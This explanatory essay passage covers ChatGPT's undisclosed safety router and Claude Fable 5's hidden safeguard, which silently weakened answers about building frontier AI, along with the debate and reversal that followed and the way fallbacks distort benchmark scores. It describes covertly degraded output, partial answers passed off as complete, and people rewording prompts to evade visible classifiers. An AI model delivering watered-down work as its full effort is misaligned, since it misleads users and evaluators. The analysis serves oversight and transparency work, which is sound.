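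Existing designs cover parts of this list. Yang's guardrail must report which rules an action triggered, the type of risk, and any warning that several harmless-looking steps add up to an attack. Sankar and colleagues' software logs a call before the tool runs and later records whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. It does not automatically retry a call whose outcome is unknown, which prevents a second refund when the first may already have gone through.

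Log designers can easily leave out the note on who was told, because they usually know how their own system behaves. Without that note, a later investigator can't tell whether an agent ignored a correction or never received one.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the Act doesn't list what each log must contain, so it doesn't expressly require a record of both the proposed action and the executed one. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log without both fails to serve its purpose because it wouldn't show how often the guardrail intervened.

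## Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT: when users were not told the answer had changed

Companies that run language models can change the answer a user gets without telling the user. In September 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT began sending some messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened certain answers and gave users no sign of it.

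### ChatGPT's safety router

ChatGPT lets paying users choose a model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models take longer to answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

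On 27 September, users who had examined ChatGPT's technical data reported that an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said it was triggered by "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025), a much wider category than acute distress. The router judged each message separately, so a conversation could switch models and then switch back. According to The Decoder, a second substitute model also seemed to handle messages that might be asking for something illegal.

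*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examines 48 logged exchanges. The model the user had selected replied to "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model replied to "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", where Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot. Both messages gave the same instruction and neither showed distress, so the router evidently reacted to more than OpenAI had first announced. This pair doesn't show whether the praise, the name or the earlier conversation triggered the switch. The logs also come from only one user, so how often it happened to other people is unknown.

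Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This helps only users who already suspect a switch, and the model that answers the question may not be the one that answered the previous message. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes an earlier update that showed the model's name when a user hovered over the Regenerate button, but users had to know to look there. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that nobody could turn the routing off, and quotes one user who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

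On 3 October, OpenAI changed which model took over. It wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking, so ChatGPT would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI still promised to name the model only when asked. An undated complaint on its user forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a more direct notice, "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message," while the menu still showed GPT-4o. OpenAI removed both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so that switch can no longer happen.

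OpenAI did not consider the substitute model worse, and someone in distress may well have got a better answer from it. But a novelist who had chosen GPT-4o for its style could get a flatter reply and start rewriting a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

### Two safeguards in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has more safeguards, went to the public.

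Fable 5's visible safeguard uses *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check each request. At launch they checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

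Anthropic described another safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page safety report, but not in the launch announcement. It applied to requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or computing systems that train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model".

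| | Visible safeguard | Hidden safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the request | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Building frontier language models |
| What answered | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, deliberately weakened |
| What the user was told | That another model had answered | Nothing |
| Anthropic's estimate of its reach | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic |

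Users could see when a request was rerouted to another model, whereas under the hidden safeguard Fable 5 itself kept answering. Some news reports confused the two. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for example, describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The hidden safeguard was also not a defence against distillation, which had its own visible fallback.

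Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers. It could modify the prompt, so that the model received something other than what the user had typed. It could apply a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of the model's weights. All three change the model or its input rather than the finished answer, as the observation filter did for the delivery drones, so a log comparing proposed answers with delivered ones would have shown no difference.

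Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 how to divide a training run among a thousand chips. The weakened answer gives a design that works but runs at half the speed of a good one. The engineer may conclude that the whole approach is slow and abandon it. If Fable 5 had refused, the engineer would at least have known to ask someone else.

Weakening a model while it runs can also have side effects. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress. The released safeguard did not increase those signs.

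### The case for secrecy

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement to developers in which Anthropic explained why it had made the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

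Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* the reasoning that a notice shows everyone which requests set off the classifier. People with bad intentions can then reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To catch the reworded versions, the company has to flag a much wider range of requests, most of them harmless. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, who can easily get round terms of service and account bans.

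This is a real advantage, and banks keep the rules of their fraud checks secret for the same reason. But a bank can still tell a customer that a payment did not go through. Under Anthropic's argument, the result must also be hidden, because an evader would use it to test the classifier.

### The case against it

In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to send flagged requests openly to a weaker model. But he objected to a model that becomes less capable without notice, and wrote that he could not trust it in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology and cybersecurity.

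Other critics questioned the company's motives. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Making the safeguard visible answers Lambert's main objection, but Howard's applies almost equally to a visible restriction, which also keeps the best model from competitors.

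The best argument against secrecy seems to be Mowshowitz's, that it could make users doubt answers the safeguard never changed. Out of a million requests, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to about 300. If users had grown suspicious about 3 percent of requests, they would have doubted 30,000 answers, at least 29,700 without cause. Mowshowitz would rather have a visible switch that catches ten times as many requests. In this example, 3,000 requests would go to Opus 4.8, which is still a strong model, and other users would have no reason to suspect that their answers had been changed.

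That comparison depends on how many users would have worried, which nobody measured. The reaction to the system card suggests the number was not small. Anthropic also made the safeguard less secret by announcing it, since someone determined to evade it could read the card and compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. Saying nothing would have avoided this only until someone discovered the safeguard.

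In Anthropic's partial defence, Mowshowitz points out that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output in ways users can't see, mostly through training. But a limit that switches on only for certain requests, especially one that affects three in ten thousand, is much harder for outside testers to find than a limit from training, which is part of the model everyone uses.

### The reversal and the present arrangement

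Anthropic backed down within about two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, who also reports that the company warned users they might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to say that requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to an Opus model, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

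Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how model switching works for Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1. Classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development. When they flag a request, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus 5 usually takes over for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

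By default, developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, and they have to set up any fallback themselves. This is closer to blocking an agent's tool call and explaining why than to replacing the call.

A notice doesn't always make the cause clear. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. A user who sees the notice after an innocent question may have to work out which attachment caused it.

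Anthropic also charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier model development block before the model has written anything. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Someone who tests thousands of wordings now has to pay for each one. The charge does part of what secrecy was meant to do, but customers also pay when their harmless requests are flagged by mistake.

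### What evaluators measured

Even a visible switch between models made evaluation harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Code recorded each fallback to Opus 4.8 as a separate event in its log, not in the answer. An evaluator who collected only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Evaluators who used the programming interface got refusals and had to either count them as failures or let Opus 4.8 try.

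Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The firm included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score.

Vals AI, another testing company, published Fable 5's results with and without Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent with Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The same change moved its score on the company's overall index by only 0.22 points, so a reader who saw only that score would not have noticed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

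Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. The 37.62-point gap between them comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, which make up about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. The lower score counts blocked questions as wrong. Since the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.62 percent of the questions, Fable 5 was right on at least 89 percent of those it did answer. The lower score still shows developers who have not set up a fallback how often the service would return a correct answer.

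A score that combines two models' results misdescribes the weaker model too. Anthropic tested its models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks for agents. Mythos 5 scored 88 percent, Fable 5 84.3 percent and Opus 4.8 82.7 percent. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but 20.9 percent of its attempts triggered a safeguard, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Developers whose work never triggers the safeguards should expect a score near 88 percent, and those whose work always does should expect one near Opus 4.8's. The 84.3 percent score applies only to developers whose work triggers the safeguards about as often as this test did.

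The score of 84.3 percent is lower than the 86.9 percent expected if the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are weighted by their shares of the attempts. The interrupted tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when continuing work that another model had begun. Chance could also explain the gap.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, provides some evidence that interruptions do harm. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, but 17.6 percent of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. GPT-5.5, a competing model, scored 23.8 percent on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0 percent overall, so the interrupted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5. The drop may still reflect Opus 4.8's lower ability, since it passed only 15.8 percent of the uninterrupted tasks by itself.

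Evaluators could sort out these results because the switches were recorded. The hidden safeguard would have left no such record. An outside group testing whether Fable 5 could speed up the development of dangerous AI would have asked the kind of question that triggered the safeguard, and could have reported that the model was less capable than it was.

### What the companies' own rules require

Both companies' published rules for their models favour open refusal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version released a month after the router came to light, says the assistant "should be explicit" when it can't fulfil an instruction, and should then carry out the remaining instructions or decline. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, tells Claude to be open about declining and not to present a watered-down result as its full effort.

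These rules govern what the model does, but software around the model did the routing and applied Anthropic's hidden safeguard. Two models can each follow OpenAI's rule perfectly while the user doesn't know that one has replaced the other. If someone else alters Claude's prompt or its internal calculations, Claude may honestly do its best and still deliver a watered-down result, which for the user is the same outcome that the constitution forbids.

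In its document, OpenAI also promises further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. Routing an emotional message to a stricter model seems significant enough to qualify. Naming the model only on request is a weak way to keep that promise, and a notice with every switched answer would be much better.

### Safe completions and the nearest permitted answer

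A company can also build the substitution into the model. GPT-5 was the first of OpenAI's main models to use a training method called *safe completions*. ACS's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT 5 after user backlash* explains that OpenAI's earlier safety training taught a model when to comply with a request and when to refuse. Safe completions train the model to give the most helpful answer that the safety rules permit. This resembles projection, but the criterion is helpfulness rather than closeness to the proposal.

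Suppose someone asks how to open a particular lock without its key, and the rules forbid step-by-step instructions. The nearest permitted text might be the same instructions with one step removed. They would look complete, and the reader would discover the gap only after trying them. It would be more helpful, and still permitted, for the system to decline to give the steps, explain in general terms how such locks work, and suggest calling a locksmith.

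Because the model learns this behaviour in training, an overseer has no separate proposal to compare with the answer and cannot calculate an override rate. It is more useful to check whether the model discloses that it has left something out. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the new style should make responses more transparent as well as more helpful. A partial answer that the model presents as complete would not be transparent, even if every sentence in it were permitted.

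ChatGPT's router and Fable 5's fallback send the request to another model and deliver whatever it writes. They are further from projection because neither searches for the permitted answer most like the forbidden one. They more closely resemble the fallback policies that take over from a robot's controller. Often there is no proposed answer to compare against, because the classifier stops the request before Fable 5 has written anything.

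The hidden safeguard's effect on the user was closer to that of a silent projection, although it did not compute a distance either. The answer came from the selected model, addressed the question and differed from the full answer mainly in quality. A slightly worse answer from the same model looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas a switch to another model can show in the tone, as it did for some ChatGPT users. An investigator would therefore need the company's own record of each intervention, including whether anyone told the user.
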